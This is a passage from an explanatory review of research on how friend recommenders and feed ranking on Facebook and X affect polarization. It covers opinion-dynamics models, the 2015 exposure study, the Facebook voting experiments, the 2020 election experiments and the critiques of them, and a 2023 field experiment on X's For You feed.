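If the software suggests the person who shares the most neighbours with Ana, it suggests Chloe. Ana's expected opinion is then 0.4, and the expected number of ties between the groups falls to 1.5. If the software picks one of the three candidates at random, her expected opinion is 0.13 and the expected number of ties between the groups rises to 2.17.

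### Suggestions from shared friends alone

Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, argue that suggesting people with many shared friends can polarize a population even if nobody is trying to avoid disagreement. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, build on this model and use the rule

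xᵢ(t+1) = 0.99·xᵢ(t) + 0.1 × (average of tanh(0.3·xⱼ(t)) over i's friends)

The function tanh hardly changes small numbers but levels off at 1 for large ones, so a very extreme friend has little more influence than a fairly extreme one. Without influence from friends, an opinion moves 1% closer to 0 at each step. Long-run opinions lie between −10 and 10.

Under this rule, friends who agree reinforce one another. A like-minded group near neutral moves 2% further from 0 at each step and eventually settles at about 9.95, which could not happen under an averaging rule. Friends on opposite sides cancel out. If two large camps of equal size hold opposite opinions, the long-run result depends on how many of each person's friends are in the other camp:

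| Share of friends in the other camp | Long-run opinions |
|---|---|
| None | 9.95 and −9.95 |
| 10% | 7.86 and −7.86 |
| 25% | 4.29 and −4.29 |
| More than about 27% | No lasting split: everyone ends near 9.95, or everyone near −9.95 |

The recommender affects opinions by changing this share. At each step, every person gains a friend and drops an old one at random. The chance of gaining a particular friend is roughly proportional to the number of shared friends raised to a power η. In the six-person network, Ana's new friend is Chloe 50% of the time at η = 1 and 80% at η = 3. Santos and colleagues found that favouring people with many shared friends produces networks in which opinions can polarize. In a summary for the University of Amsterdam, they explain that the suggestions create tight-knit communities, which can then keep their differing opinions.

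The 2021 paper also considers populations in which some people shift their opinions towards those of opponents they meet and others shift away. In these populations, connecting people with few shared friends moderated opinions.

### Mixing shared friends with shared opinions

Dantas Franco and colleagues combine two kinds of similarity. The probability that the software suggests person j to person i is

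ρ × (opinion similarity) + (1 − ρ) × (structural similarity)

where each kind of similarity is a share that adds up to 1 over all candidates. Structural similarity is the share from common neighbours, with the exponent η. Opinion similarity falls as the distance between two opinions grows, and has an exponent of its own. At ρ = 0 the software uses only shared friends, as in the 2021 model, and at ρ = 1 it uses only opinions. The researchers chose settings under which random suggestions lead to agreement, so that any lasting division comes from the recommender.

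They simulated 100 people and repeated each setting 50 times. They measured polarization as the standard deviation of opinions and radicalization as the average distance from neutral. When the two exponents were equal, polarization appeared at every value of ρ once the exponents were high enough. When opinions had more weight, polarization appeared at exponents of about 1, and the population usually split into two camps of similar size with no ties between them. When shared friends had more weight, polarization required exponents above 1, and the population split into a large majority on one side and many small opposing groups.

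Radicalization was lowest when the software gave strong weight to similar opinions (an exponent of 4) and little weight to shared friends (η below about 0.4), with ρ between roughly 0.5 and 0.75. In that range of ρ, two camps of similar size stayed connected and held milder opinions. At lower values of ρ, everyone ended up on the same side. At higher values, the camps lost contact and became more extreme.

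The six-person network shows why weak matching on shared friends helps. With an exponent of 4, opinion similarity almost always selects Chloe for Ana. If ρ is 0.65 and η is 0.3, the software still suggests Finn or Gita 22% of the time, because structural similarity hardly distinguishes between candidates. With η = 3, that share falls to 7%. The extra ties between camps keep opinions milder, as in the table of long-run opinions.

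Dantas Franco and colleagues attribute this effect to shared friends. But when η is close to 0, the structural part of the score is nearly random, so most of the benefit may come from relaxing the match on opinions. This is consistent with their supplementary results, where for ρ above 0.65 radicalization was lowest only when η was negative, meaning that the software preferred people with fewer shared friends.

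### Why friends of friends can break a network apart

*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) uses an adaptive voter model with 100 people, who start evenly split between two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen person either copies the opinion of a random friend or replaces one friendship with a tie to someone who already agrees with them. The new friend can be anyone in the network under global rewiring, but must be a friend of a friend under local rewiring, which imitates a link recommender.

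If people only copy, everyone ends up with the same opinion. With global rewiring, the network splits in two once people change friends often enough, and each part holds one opinion. The more friends people have, the more often they must change them before the network splits. Local rewiring has no clear threshold. Small groups and isolated people appear even when people rarely change friends, and the largest group shrinks steadily as people change friends more often. In networks that started with tight clusters, separate groups most often had about 8 people out of 100. Networks where people had more friends produced fewer groups.

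The reason is that a friend of a friend always belongs to the same connected part of the network, so under local rewiring a group that breaks away can never rejoin the rest. Global rewiring can reconnect two groups that share an opinion. The same limit on local rewiring probably also explains why Dantas Franco and colleagues found the most separate groups at ρ = 0, although some randomness in their recommender allows an occasional tie between groups.

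Veider and colleagues count a population as more polarized when the two opinions are more evenly balanced and people's friends mostly agree with them. By this measure, local rewiring increased polarization. Their model can't show whether anyone became more extreme, because it has only two opinions.

### Which starting networks are vulnerable

Cinus and colleagues tested how the effect of a people recommender depends on the initial network. They generated networks of 400 people with about 5,500 follow links and varied their homophily and modularity. Homophily was the probability that a person held the opinion assigned to their community instead of a random one. Modularity was the extent to which links stayed inside communities. They compared simulations with and without a recommender. Opinions changed either by the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule or by a rule under which people share evidence about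 whether a statement is true, and the two rules gave similar results.

They measured echo chambers by the correlation between people's opinions and the average opinion of those they follow. All the recommenders raised this correlation when homophily was above 0.5 and modularity was below 0.3, that is, when people tended to agree with their community but still had many links outside it. When homophily was low, the effect was very small and sometimes negative. In networks that were already divided into communities, Personalized PageRank and SALSA often weakened echo chambers, because they can suggest distant people. A recommender that matched people by opinion strengthened echo chambers overall.

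A second measure gave a different ranking. It is high when a random walk along follow links rarely crosses between people with opinions below 0.5 and people with opinions above it. By this measure, Personalized PageRank and SALSA raised polarization in most networks, while the Jaccard index slightly lowered it, except in networks that were already polarized. Cinus and colleagues suggest that the random walks in Personalized PageRank and SALSA find candidates throughout a user's own community and so separate it from others, whereas the Jaccard index uses only immediate neighbours. Whether a recommender looks harmful can therefore depend on whether researchers examine each person's surroundings or the whole network.

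Replacing even a small share of Personalized PageRank's suggestions with people who held different opinions reversed its effect on both measures. Cinus and colleagues note that real users might be unlikely to follow such people. More diverse suggestions may have another drawback. In simulations by Tommasel and Menczer using data on COVID-19 misinformation, recommenders that favoured diverse connections suggested more people who spread misinformation, according to *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), an audit of Twitter's friend recommender.

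### Showing more of some friends and less of others

A platform can also change who is heard without suggesting anyone, by showing users more posts from some friends and fewer from others. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, model this as a change in the strength of ties. Each person's opinion settles at

xᵢ = (uᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ) ÷ (dᵢ + 1)

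where uᵢ is the prejudice, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between i and j, and dᵢ is the total strength of i's ties. This is the Friedkin–Johnsen model with λᵢ = 1/(dᵢ + 1), so people with more friends hold less firmly to their prejudice.

The platform adjusts the ties to minimize Dandekar's measure of disagreement between friends, on the assumption that users engage more with content they agree with. Opinions then settle again, the platform readjusts the ties, and the cycle repeats. Each person's total tie strength must stay the same, and the whole set of strengths can move only a limited distance from the original.

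Chitra and Musco tried this on a Twitter network of 548 people discussing an election in Delhi and a Reddit network of 556 people discussing politics. They estimated people's opinions from the tone of their posts and measured polarization as the sum of squared distances from the average opinion. With a limit of 0.5, which allows a change up to half as large as the original set of strengths, polarization rose about 60-fold on Twitter and 700-fold on Reddit. On Reddit, disagreement also rose at this limit, although the platform's goal was to reduce it.

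The 700-fold increase is so large partly because the population began close to agreement. Polarization in the Reddit network cannot exceed 556, so it must have started below about 0.8, with people typically within 0.04 of the average opinion. The network had about 32 ties per person, which gives prejudice a weight of only about 3%. People's friends therefore largely determine their opinions, and changing who they hear has a large effect.

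Chitra and Musco call this state fragile consensus and analyse it with two equal groups whose prejudices are 1 and −1. Suppose each person has k friends in the other group and any number in their own. By symmetry, everyone in the first group settles at the same opinion x, and everyone in the second at −x. Friends in one's own group have no net effect, because they hold the same opinion. The formula then reduces to x = 1 − 2k·x, so

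x = 1 ÷ (2k + 1)

Opinions settle at about 0.05 and −0.05 when each person has ten friends in the other group. With two such friends, they settle at 0.2 and −0.2, and the sum of squared distances is almost 18 times as high. With none, everyone returns to their prejudice. The number of friends in one's own group makes no difference.

Chitra and Musco's remedy adds a penalty on the sum of squared tie strengths to the platform's goal. Because the total strength of each person's ties is fixed, the penalty is smallest when those ties are equally strong, so the platform makes many small changes instead of a few large ones. With a penalty weight of 0.2, polarization rose by at most 4% in both networks, whatever the limit on changes. Disagreement rose by up to 5%, which they consider small. Since the platform's goal is to reduce disagreement, a platform that adopts the remedy may do slightly worse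 than one that leaves the ties alone.

### Accepting suggestions and losing old friends

Dantas Franco and colleagues assume that users accept every suggestion, including those from the opposing camp. If Ana instead accepted everyone who agrees with her but only half of those who don't, then with ρ = 0.65 and η = 0.3, opponents would make up 12% of her new friends instead of 22%, and much of the moderating effect could disappear. Cinus and colleagues make acceptance more likely for candidates with higher scores. Letting some users accept more often than others hardly changed their results.

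Several of the models also remove an old tie whenever a new one forms. The justification is that people can keep up with only so many friends. But on most platforms, following someone new doesn't remove anyone. Ana's next opinion would be 0.3 if she added Chloe and kept both Ben and Dev, and 0.6 if Chloe replaced Dev.

Which tie users drop matters even more. Cinus and colleagues repeated their simulations of Personalized PageRank with users who were more likely to unfollow people they disagreed with. The table shows the change in the correlation between users' opinions and those of the accounts they follow, compared with no recommender, under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule.

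| Starting network | Random unfollowing | Unfollowing people who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Low homophily, low modularity | −0.03 | +0.64 |
| Low homophily, high modularity | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| High homophily, low modularity | +0.08 | +0.76 |
| High homophily, high modularity | 0.00 | +0.08 |

Nobody unfollowed anyone in the simulations without a recommender, so much of the increase in the last column could come from users' selective unfollowing rather than from the recommender.

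*Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco, 2021) separates the effect of how people drop friends from the effect of how software suggests new ones. Its model uses the same Friedkin–Johnsen rule as Chitra and Musco, and replaces about 10% of ties at each step. Polarization became high when people tended to drop friends who disagreed with them and the software suggested friends of friends. It stayed low when either of these was replaced with a random choice. The exception was dense random networks, where almost anyone can be a friend of a friend, so the suggestions are practically random anyway.

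In Santos and colleagues' model, by contrast, suggestions from shared friends are enough, even though people drop ties at random. The difference probably comes from the opinion rules. Under the tanh rule, like-minded friends reinforce one another, whereas under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule they can at most bring a person back to the group's prejudices.

Bhalla and colleagues also kept a few ties permanent, to represent family and coworkers. Making just 5% of ties permanent limited polarization considerably and kept the network connected. The models by Dantas Franco, Cinus, Veider and their colleagues have no permanent ties, so groups in them probably lose contact more easily than real groups do.

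Few of these results come from real networks, and none comes from observing how people respond to suggestions. Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021), in *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, simulated well-known recommenders on real Twitter networks, with opinions changing by DeGroot averaging. Some recommenders increased polarization and others reduced it. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* notes that earlier research on how friend recommenders affect polarization was limited to simulations. A later field experiment on X measured changes in whom people follow, but it varied the feed instead of the suggestions.

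## Facebook: friends, ranking and political attitudes

Facebook has most of the parts that the models treat separately: ties between users, suggestions for new ties, a ranked feed, and clicks that affect later rankings. The company has records of what hundreds of millions of people saw. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), who all worked at Facebook, used such records to estimate how much opposing political news users miss because of their friends, the ranking and their own clicks.

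### Where opposing news drops out

The data covered 10.1 million US users who stated a political affiliation on their profiles, and 226,000 articles on subjects such as politics and world affairs, over six months from July 2014. Bakshy and colleagues scored each article by the average affiliation of the users who shared it. An article therefore counts as opposing for a liberal if mostly conservatives shared it, regardless of its content.

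Ranking made an opposing article 8% less likely than an agreeing one to appear on a liberal's screen, and 5% less likely to appear on a conservative's. Once an article appeared, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it was opposing, and conservatives 17% less likely. The first two rows of the table are the paper's estimates, and the last two are calculated from these percentages.

| Share of articles from the other side | Liberals | Conservatives |
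|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| On the screen after ranking | 22.5% | 34% |
| Clicked | 21.5% | 30% |

Friends account for most of the loss among liberals, and ranking lowers exposure by only about one percentage point in either group. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that who people are friends with matters most, and that users' choices limit exposure more than the algorithm does. The conclusion about choices fits conservatives but not liberals, for whom the ranking effect (8%) was slightly larger than the click effect (6%). Rossi and colleagues cited Bakshy and colleagues' study when they acknowledged that their single-reader model leaves out friends.

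One weakness is that the sample includes only people who describe themselves as liberal or conservative on their profiles. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, point out that only a small minority of active adult users do this. These people may choose friends and articles differently from everyone else.

Comparing the stages is also harder than the table suggests, because they affect one another. Facebook's software ranked articles partly by which websites a user had clicked on before and which friends the user interacted with. If a conservative ignores liberal articles for a month, the software shows fewer of them the next month. The study counts that loss under ranking, although the user's choices caused it. What friends share also depends on what the ranking showed them.

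The click figures also leave out one effect of ranking. People click less on articles further down the feed, and Bakshy and colleagues adjusted for this to isolate users' preferences. If the software tended to place opposing articles lower, neither figure includes the clicks those articles lost as a result.

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million US users and did not rely on self-described partisans. It compared the political news that users could have seen, the news they saw and the news they engaged with. Liberal and conservative audiences were highly separated, and the separation grew at each stage. According to Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, news from Pages (public profiles of organisations and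 public figures) and groups was much more segregated than news from friends. The 2015 study looked only at friends' shares, so it missed this more divided part of the feed.

The size of the ranking effect depends on whether researchers score whole websites or individual articles. A newspaper's website can have a balanced audience even if liberals read one half of its articles and conservatives the other half, so scoring whole websites hides some segregation. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, by Messing, who also worked on the 2015 study, argues that this problem affects much of the research. When researchers score individual articles, segregation in the 2020 data is about the same before ranking as after it.

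### Friends' faces and votes

These studies measure what people could see, saw and clicked, but not how friends influence one another. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) came closer to measuring this. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million Facebook users saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a button to announce that they had voted and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

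Bond and colleagues then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw friends' faces than among people who saw either no message or the message without faces. The message without faces made no difference compared with no message, although that estimate has a margin of error of about half a point.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and 280,000 through close friends. For each close friend who got the message with faces, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Close friends were the pairs who interacted most on the site, about 7% of all friendships. The other 93% had no detectable effect on voting. The researchers think some of the influence probably happened face to face.

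Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and matched 15 million users to voting records. Seeing the message raised a user's own turnout by 0.24 percentage points. Each close friend who saw it in a banner above the feed added 0.10 points, and users had about five close friends on average, so the effect through friends was about twice the direct one. They also varied whether users saw posts in the feed reporting that friends had voted, but showing someone these posts had almost no effect on that person's close friends (0.01 points each).

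Both experiments measured whether people voted, not which side they favoured. Getting a friend to vote may be much easier than changing the friend's mind about a party. The experiments do show that an effect on one user can spread along social ties, mostly strong ones, and grow larger than the effect on the people who got the message.

### Three changes to the feed in 2020

Three experiments in the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, published in July 2023, measured attitudes. Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with outside academics to change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. The experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election.

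Nyhan and colleagues reduced the visibility of posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. In a third experiment, also led by Guess and reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the researchers removed posts that friends had reshared.

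| Change | Participants | Effect on what people saw | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer like-minded posts | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of views instead of 53.7% | None measurable on eight measures |
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content; on Facebook, less uncivil content and more from moderate friends | No significant change |
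| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | No significant change, but people knew less about the news |

Nyhan and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the models, because it reduced the one-sidedness that confirmation bias and homophily produce. Opposing sources replaced only part of the lost like-minded content, rising from 20.7% to 27.9% of views, while sources with no clear leaning rose more, from 25.6% to 35.9%. Participants also became more likely to click on, like or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw, so their preference for content they agreed with did not weaken.

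The eight measures included feelings towards the two parties, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations (the typical distance between a person and the average). The eighth, on how consistently people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 and not statistically significant. Nyhan and colleagues confidently rule out effects of 0.12 or more. They also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with strong views or little digital experience, and none was significant.

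Rossi's single-reader model would predict a larger change. If a like-minded post counts as +1, an opposing post as −1 and any other post as 0, the average position of the feed was 0.33 in the control group and 0.08 in the treated group. For a reader who gives equal weight to prejudice and to the feed, as in the earlier example, the long-run opinion would fall by half the difference, about 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. If opinions on that scale have a standard deviation of 0.5, the fall is a quarter of a standard deviation, twice the smallest effect the experiment can rule out. Real users must give the feed less weight than this, or change their opinions too slowly for the effect to show within three months. Less weight is plausible, since only about 7% of the content the median Facebook user saw was political.

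In the chronological experiment, the usual ranking had some moderating effects. Messing points out that it showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. Users with the chronological feed also spent much less time on the platforms, so the experiment changed both the amount and the mix of what they saw.

Reshared posts reach a user through a chain of ties, from people the user may not know. Removing them lowered news knowledge by 0.07 standard deviations, according to Cunningham's (2023) critique of the three experiments. In Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Guess attributes this to more reshared content coming from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Friends therefore passed on some useful information, and removing reshares did not make people less divided.

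### What an experiment on single users misses

All three experiments changed the feeds of individual users while their friends kept their normal feeds. Comparing treated and untreated users gives the full effect of a change only if one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. When it does, statisticians call the problem interference.

In the 2010 voting experiment, 98% of users got the message with faces, so nearly all the friends of an untreated user had seen it. Influence from friends therefore raised turnout by about the same amount in both groups and cancelled out when Bond and colleagues compared them, leaving only the direct effect of 0.39 points. To measure the friends' influence, they had to compare the friends of treated users with the friends of untreated ones. They estimated that close friends added about 1.8 points per user.

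The 2020 experiments, by contrast, each changed the feeds of only about 12,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly adult users in the United States. If participants were scattered at random, a user with 149 friends, the average in Bond's sample, would have had less than a 1% chance of having even one friend with a changed feed. The researchers surveyed only participants, so they could not look for changes in friends' attitudes.

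The averaging models give a rough idea of the part that goes missing. Suppose a person gives a weight of w to friends, f to the feed and the rest to a fixed prejudice. If the feed of this person alone shifts by an amount d, the friends stay where they are and the person's opinion shifts by f × d. If everyone's feed shifts by d, the friends move too, and each person's long-run shift D satisfies

D = f × d + w × D

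which gives D = f × d ÷ (1 − w). The individual experiment therefore detects only a fraction 1 − w of the full effect. That is 60% if friends have a weight of 0.4 and 10% if they have a weight of 0.9. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, too small for these experiments to distinguish from zero, could then be 0.05 or 0.3 for a whole population.

If the feed had no direct influence on opinions, friends would have no effect to multiply. The formula assumes that people's opinions move closer together through averaging, and a population in which opponents push each other further apart could react differently. It also leaves out publishers, who have no reason to write differently when one user's feed changes but might if the whole platform changed.

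A platform could reduce the problem by changing the feeds of whole communities and comparing them with other communities. Friends in different communities would still influence each other somewhat, and small effects would be harder to detect because there are far fewer communities than users.

### The dispute over the 2020 results

Cunningham argues that the experiments were too limited a test of whether social media has polarized the United States. The surveys measured attitudes after about a month and a half of treatment on average, and the effects were below 0.03 standard deviations. Hostility between the parties' supporters has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. Allowing for longer exposure, the effect of friends also being treated, and other differences, Cunningham roughly guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the experiments would detect.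 Twenty times the measured effects would be at most 0.6 standard deviations, which is more than half of the 40-year rise.

Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media is the main cause of polarization. In the United States, polarization had been growing for about 20 years before social media, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online. Other countries show no consistent rise.

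The researchers accept much of the point about time. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the project, said in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that a study lasting two years instead of three months, or one run away from an election, might have produced different results. Nyhan and colleagues write that their design cannot capture effects that built up over years of using Facebook, though they found no sign that the results differed by how long people had been on the platform. They also warn that increasing like-minded content could polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them, but they ruled out testing an increase on ethical grounds.

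Researchers who later ran an experiment on X suspected that switching off a feed algorithm has little effect because earlier use has a lasting influence on users, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*.

Another objection is that Meta changed its feed while the experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a different Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day. Guess and colleagues had not mentioned the emergency changes when they reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

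Some of that gap probably came from the temporary measures. If they had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%. They applied only from early November, so the gap in a normal period would probably be between 22% and 41%. This affects the claim that ranking protects users from untrustworthy news more than it affects the finding on attitudes. With a normal ranked feed, the two groups would have seen more similar amounts of such news, so there is no obvious reason to expect a larger difference in attitudes.

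In the experiment on like-minded sources, both groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency changes probably affected both and the comparison between them is still valid. But the result may not hold for Facebook without those changes.

Guess and colleagues wrote that their results might have differed with another ranking system. Critics replied that this caveat was not enough. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of an exchange with two members of the project, objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and that relying on Meta's own classifiers makes the findings hard to replicate. Nyhan and colleagues, in the project's defense, state that the outside academics took no payment, registered their analysis plan in advance and had the final say over the text, and that Meta could not block publication. These safeguards protect the analysis but could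 not stop Meta from altering the feed.

### Newer results from the same project

A 2026 paper from the project fits the same pattern. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the election, in a study of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They found no detectable effects on polarization, political knowledge, turnout or views of the candidates.

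*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment that removed posts by sources that had repeatedly published false claims. Exposure to these sources in the feed fell by about 70% on both platforms, but attitudes and beliefs did not measurably change, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content.

The change was small for most users. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, notes in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that it removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw, but about 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5% of users saw from Pages and groups. An average effect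 near zero could hide an effect in that small group, for which the estimates are less precise.

Rizoiu also questions the study's baseline, because Meta's emergency measures had already reduced untrustworthy content in the control group's feed. He also questions its definition of an untrustworthy source, which included only sources that fact-checkers had flagged twice. The only available estimate of what fact-checkers miss is for misleading posts about COVID vaccines, where the posts they never flagged had 46 times the total impact of those they did.

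Researchers can no longer repeat this experiment in the United States, because Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in April 2025. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger argues that the whole project has the same problem. Its estimates are precise, but platforms change too quickly for other researchers to replicate them.

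## X: how the feed chooses posts and what a field experiment found

X, formerly Twitter, has two feeds. The Following feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, and the For You feed, which is the default, adds posts from strangers and ranks everything. X published code for the For You feed in 2023 and again in 2026, so outsiders can see where other people affect what a user is shown. The 2020 Facebook experiments turned the ranked feed off for some users. A 2023 experiment on X turned its ranked feed off for some users and on for others who had not been using it.

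### How the 2023 feed found posts

Twitter described the system in a blog post about the code. For each visit, the software picked about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts, scored them and applied filters. On average, half of the posts in the finished feed came from accounts the user followed.

The software chose among those accounts using Real Graph, a model that predicts how likely two users are to interact. If Ana follows both Ben and Dev but replies only to Ben, she sees more of Ben's posts. Chitra and Musco modelled this kind of adjustment as a change in the strength of ties.

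The software found posts from accounts the user did not follow in two main ways. One method, which supplied about 15% of the feed, searched records of follows and reactions for posts that people the user followed, or people with similar interests, had reacted to. The other method, which supplied more, represented users and posts as lists of numbers and looked for close matches. Its best-known component, SimClusters, sorted users into 145,000 overlapping communities, each centred on a group of influential accounts. The smallest had a few thousand members and the largest hundreds of millions.

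A post's numbers came from its popularity in each community. Suppose Ana's interests are 0.8 cycling and 0.2 local business. A post popular mainly with cyclists, with numbers (0.9, 0.1), scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for her. One popular mainly with business owners, with numbers (0.1, 0.9), scores 0.26. If cyclists like a post against the road toll, Ana may see it even if nobody she follows has reacted to it. Davidson and Ye suggested that grouping similar users might let different content go viral in different groups, and SimClusters works roughly that way.

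Finally, a neural network with about 48 million parameters predicted ten kinds of engagement for every candidate post, regardless of which method had found it. The network learned from all users' reactions, so strangers' behaviour also affected the order in which Ana saw her friends' posts.

### What changed in 2026

X released code for a new system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. X (2026) says that a component called Thunder collects recent posts from followed accounts, while Phoenix searches everyone else's posts with a two-tower model. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then ranks both sets together based on the user's history of likes, replies and other actions. X says it has removed every hand-designed feature and most hand-written rules.

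| Component | Release | Social ties or collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | Both | Social ties |
| Real Graph | 2023 | Social ties, weighted by past behaviour |
| Search through follows and reactions | 2023 | Both |
| SimClusters | 2023 | Collaborative filtering |
| Phoenix search | 2026 | Collaborative filtering |
| Final ranking | Both | Collaborative filtering, applied to friends' and strangers' posts |

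The ranking scores each post by multiplying the predicted probability of each of 15 actions by a weight and adding the results. Blocking or reporting an author counts against a post. One of the 15 actions is following the author, so the ranking can favour posts that create ties. With made-up weights of 1 for a like and 4 for a follow, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a follow scores 0.14. A post with an 8% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a follow scores 0.16 and ranks higher. An update in May 2026 also added suggestions of whom to follow as a source for the feed.

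Published code gives only a partial view of either system. NYU's CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, noted that the 2023 release was incomplete without the trained models and their data. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann calls the 2026 code less transparent than it first appears. Earlier versions referred explicitly to Elon Musk's posts and to Republican and Democratic posts, whereas a learned model now selects posts. In August 2026 X added its main ranking code and content filters. According to Punto Informatico's *X spiega come funziona la visibilità dei post*, the filters have no labels for political content. Even without such labels, a learned model can favour one side if posts from that side get more reactions.

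### Seven weeks on one feed or the other

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested how the For You feed affects political opinions. They worked without X's cooperation and used the polling company YouGov to recruit people in the US who used X at least several times a month. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 3,759 had been using For You and 1,206 Following, which then showed the newest posts first.

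The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. About 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time. The design contains two experiments, one on people who had been using Following and one on people who had been using For You. The table gives the percentages for all four groups.

| | Stayed on Following | Switched to For You | Stayed on For You | Switched to Following |
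|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

All five differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two are. Switching to For You moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current news (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). It raised engagement by 0.14. Switching to Following did not significantly change the index (0.02) or engagement (−0.06).

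Neither switch affected people's party identification or their affective polarization, which is the gap between their feelings towards their own party and towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks. In the models' terms, the population's opinions moved in one direction, but its two camps did not become more hostile.

The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Biased assimilation could produce this difference, but a rule that moves everyone towards the content they see would not.

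### Why switching off did not undo switching on

Imprecise measurement alone does not explain the missing effect of switching off. More people took part in that half of the experiment, and its margin of error on the index is about 0.045, which is small enough to rule out a reversal more than about a quarter as large as the effect of switching on.

After seven weeks, people who switched to For You also held opinions close to those of people who had used it all along, as one would expect if For You shifts opinions to a new level and they stay there. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study. Those who had chosen Following were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences did not change the results, though Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still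 explain part of the asymmetry.

To look for another explanation, the researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would get under each setting. For You showed more posts by political activists (27% against 22%) and far fewer by news organisations (11% against 27%). It raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and that of liberal posts by 1.0.

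On the scale used for the Facebook experiment, For You raised the average position of the feed by only about 0.02. This would move a reader like Rossi's by about 0.02 standard deviations, a sixth of the measured shift. The feed's average slant therefore seems too small to explain the result under an averaging rule.

### Follows that outlast the feed

Gauthier and colleagues also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end of the experiment. People who had switched to For You were 0.17 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative accounts and 0.18 more likely to follow conservative political activists. People who had switched to Following apparently kept the accounts they already had, and the types of accounts they followed did not change significantly.

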